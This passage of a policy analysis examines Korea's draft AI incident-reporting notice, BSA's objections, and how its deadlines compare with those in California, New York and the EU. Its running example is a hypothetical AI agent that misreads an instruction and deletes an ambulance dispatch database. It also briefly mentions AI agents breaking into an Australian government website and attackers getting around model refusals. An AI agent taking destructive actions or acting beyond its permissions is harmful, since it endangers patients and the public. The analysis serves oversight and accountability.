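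BSA also points out that the draft does not make clear which company must report, and that a developer may not hear of an accident unless the deployer tells it. BSA's worry that a developer could be punished for an accident it could not have known about seems exaggerated, since the 24 hours start only when the company becomes aware. The more serious problem is that the ministry, in this example, first hears of the deletion 54 hours after it happened. The customer knew much earlier but, as a user, has no duty to report. The company could fix this by requiring customers in its contracts to call it immediately.

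BSA also asks that companies be able to rely on their existing incident-handling procedures, such as those based on NIST's cybersecurity framework or the international standard ISO/IEC 27035. This would avoid a lot of duplicate paperwork after a break-in. It would help less in the dispatch centre case, where no attacker was involved and the company has to explain why its agent misunderstood an ordinary instruction.

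### Deadlines in California, New York and the EU

BSA considers the 24-hour deadline inconsistent with foreign laws. The table applies those laws to the ambulance case, assuming that the death would be reportable under each law and that the reporting period starts at 09:00 on 6 April.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Date in the ambulance case |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, draft notice | 24 hours | 7 April |
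| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | 9 April |
| EU, largest general-purpose models (code of practice) | 2 to 15 days; 10 days for a death | 16 April |
| EU, high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days; 10 days if the system may have caused a death | None before December 2027 |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 21 April, or 7 April |

The assumption is generous for New York, whose law mainly covers much larger disasters. The state has begun preparing to supervise companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which must register and publish their safety policies from 2027, according to *"중대 사고 시 72시간 내 보고"…美 뉴욕, 첨단 AI 기업 감독 본격화* (김, 2026).

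For Europe, BSA cites Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, a category based on use, like Korea's high-impact AI. Reports are generally due within 15 days, but within ten if a death may have resulted and within two for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, until December 2027 (이광욱, 2026, *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*).

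The EU's duties for the largest general-purpose models are a closer match for Article 32. Article 55 requires their providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice sets the deadlines: two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The code is voluntary, but providers that do not use it may find it harder to prove compliance, according to Korea AISI's *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026).

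BSA could have argued more strongly against the 15-day limit for results by citing the code's deadline for final reports, which is 60 days after a company has resolved the incident, with updates in the meantime. Under the Korean draft, the company in the example has to explain the whole accident by 22 April, one day after California's ordinary deadline for reporting that it happened.

For the first report, the gap is smaller than BSA suggests, because California also requires a report within 24 hours when people are in imminent danger. On that Tuesday morning the agent was still running on other customers' computers with the same fault, so California's shorter deadline might well have applied. Korea's network law already requires online services to report a cyber intrusion within 24 hours of learning of it, so a company with Korean customers should have somebody who can send such a report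 at short notice.

### The case for a fast first report

A developer usually supplies the same model to many customers, so a fault that appears at one dispatch centre can appear at another the next day. Attackers who have found a way around a model's refusals can use it against new victims until the developer blocks it. A government that hears about the first case within a day can warn hospitals and power companies, but a warning after 15 days may come too late to help them.

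An Australian case shows why a government may not want to let the company decide when and what to disclose. In September 2026 OpenAI told the Australian government that AI agents had broken into a government website. The government judged the information insufficient, ZDNet Korea reports, and in November it announced plans for a law with compulsory incident reports, independent assessments and a new regulator. The problem was the quality of the information more than its speed, so a short deadline would have helped only if the government could also have demanded the missing details.

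BSA replies that short deadlines take people away from the emergency, and that too many reports would bury the serious ones. The first objection depends on how much the ministry asks for. If the first report is a short form with the time, the product, the known harm and a telephone number, one employee can complete it while the engineers work. The draft requires the difficult analysis only in the last report. The second objection is stronger, because an official who receives hundreds of notices about false statements by chatbots could miss the one about ambulances. A narrower definition of an incident would address this, but a longer deadline would only delay the same number of reports.

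### Whether to finish the reform first

BSA mainly asks the ministry to postpone the notice until it has finished reviewing the Act, then consult again on a new draft. It argues that companies would otherwise prepare documents and procedures for duties that the ministry may soon change, and that the notice would pre-empt the study group. In its December 2025 comments, BSA had already asked the ministry to suspend obligations on businesses.

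The law is unsettled. Besides Kim Sung-won's bill on dangerous models, 안 describes a bill that Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and other lawmakers filed in June. It would require companies to set an AI agent's permissions in advance and to manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. The company in the ambulance example would have to change its procedures again if that bill passed.

The ministry does not appear to have answered BSA's objections in public. When it launched the study group in March, it acknowledged that some of the opinions it had received needed further discussion or changes to the Act and decree, which is roughly BSA's argument. By the autumn its emphasis had shifted. *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표* (김, 2026) reports that on 30 September Lee Jin-su, the ministry official in charge of AI policy, said Korea had been laying the groundwork for a balance between innovation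 and safety and now needed to strengthen its ability to deal with the risks of advanced AI. Lee was talking about a national plan and did not mention the notice.

Postponing the whole notice would leave companies without a binding form or deadline for their reports, even though Article 32 is already in force. The ministry could instead split the notice and delay only the rules on modified models and on counting compute for a few months, since those depend on questions the study group is discussing. It could require accident reports now from any developer that trained a covered system from start to finish, because that developer is responsible for the system under every proposal. If the Assembly later changed the test for who is covered, the reporting form would need little revision.

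### The notice and the national safety plan in December 2026

The ministry seems not to have finalised the notice by early December 2026. *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, is recent enough to include the decree's amendment of 20 July and lists several guidelines but no safety notice. There is no revised draft either, so it is not known whether the ministry has accepted any of BSA's suggestions. Until it adopts a notice, the 24-hour report remains advice in the guideline, and the seven-day and 15-day reports are only proposals.

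The ministry also aims to complete a national plan for AI safety in December, provisionally titled the "national AI safety ecosystem master plan". About 25 people began advising on it in October, including officials, representatives of Korean and foreign AI companies and industry associations, and experts in technology and law. The AI Safety Institute is also taking part. According to 김, the draft's three aims are a national system for managing AI safety, a stronger ability to respond to the dangers of advanced AI, and safer AI in everyday life. The ministry planned to consult other ministries before finalizing it. No final version had appeared by 5 December.

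The plan is a statement of policy, so it cannot change Article 32 or replace the notice, but it could affect whether the reports are useful. When a first report arrives at 08:30, somebody has to read it, decide whether other customers are in danger and call them. The draft notice, as BSA presents it, covers what companies must send but not what happens after a report arrives. The plan could give the AI Safety Institute the job of assessing reports and calling customers, with the staff to do it at night, or set up a way to pass warnings to hospitals and utilities.

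The AI safety master plan could also deal with the people AI harms. Digital Today's *AI safety master plan talks gather pace* reported a call for clearer rights and procedures for them at a meeting on the plan on 6 February. The reports described in BSA's filing go only to the ministry, so in the ambulance case, the patient's family might never learn that an AI agent had deleted the database. Kim Myung-joo, the head of the AI Safety Institute, told 김 in November that people need somewhere to take the new problems AI causes them. A duty to tell victims would probably need an amendment to the Act, but a public office that helps them find out what happened could start once it had funding.
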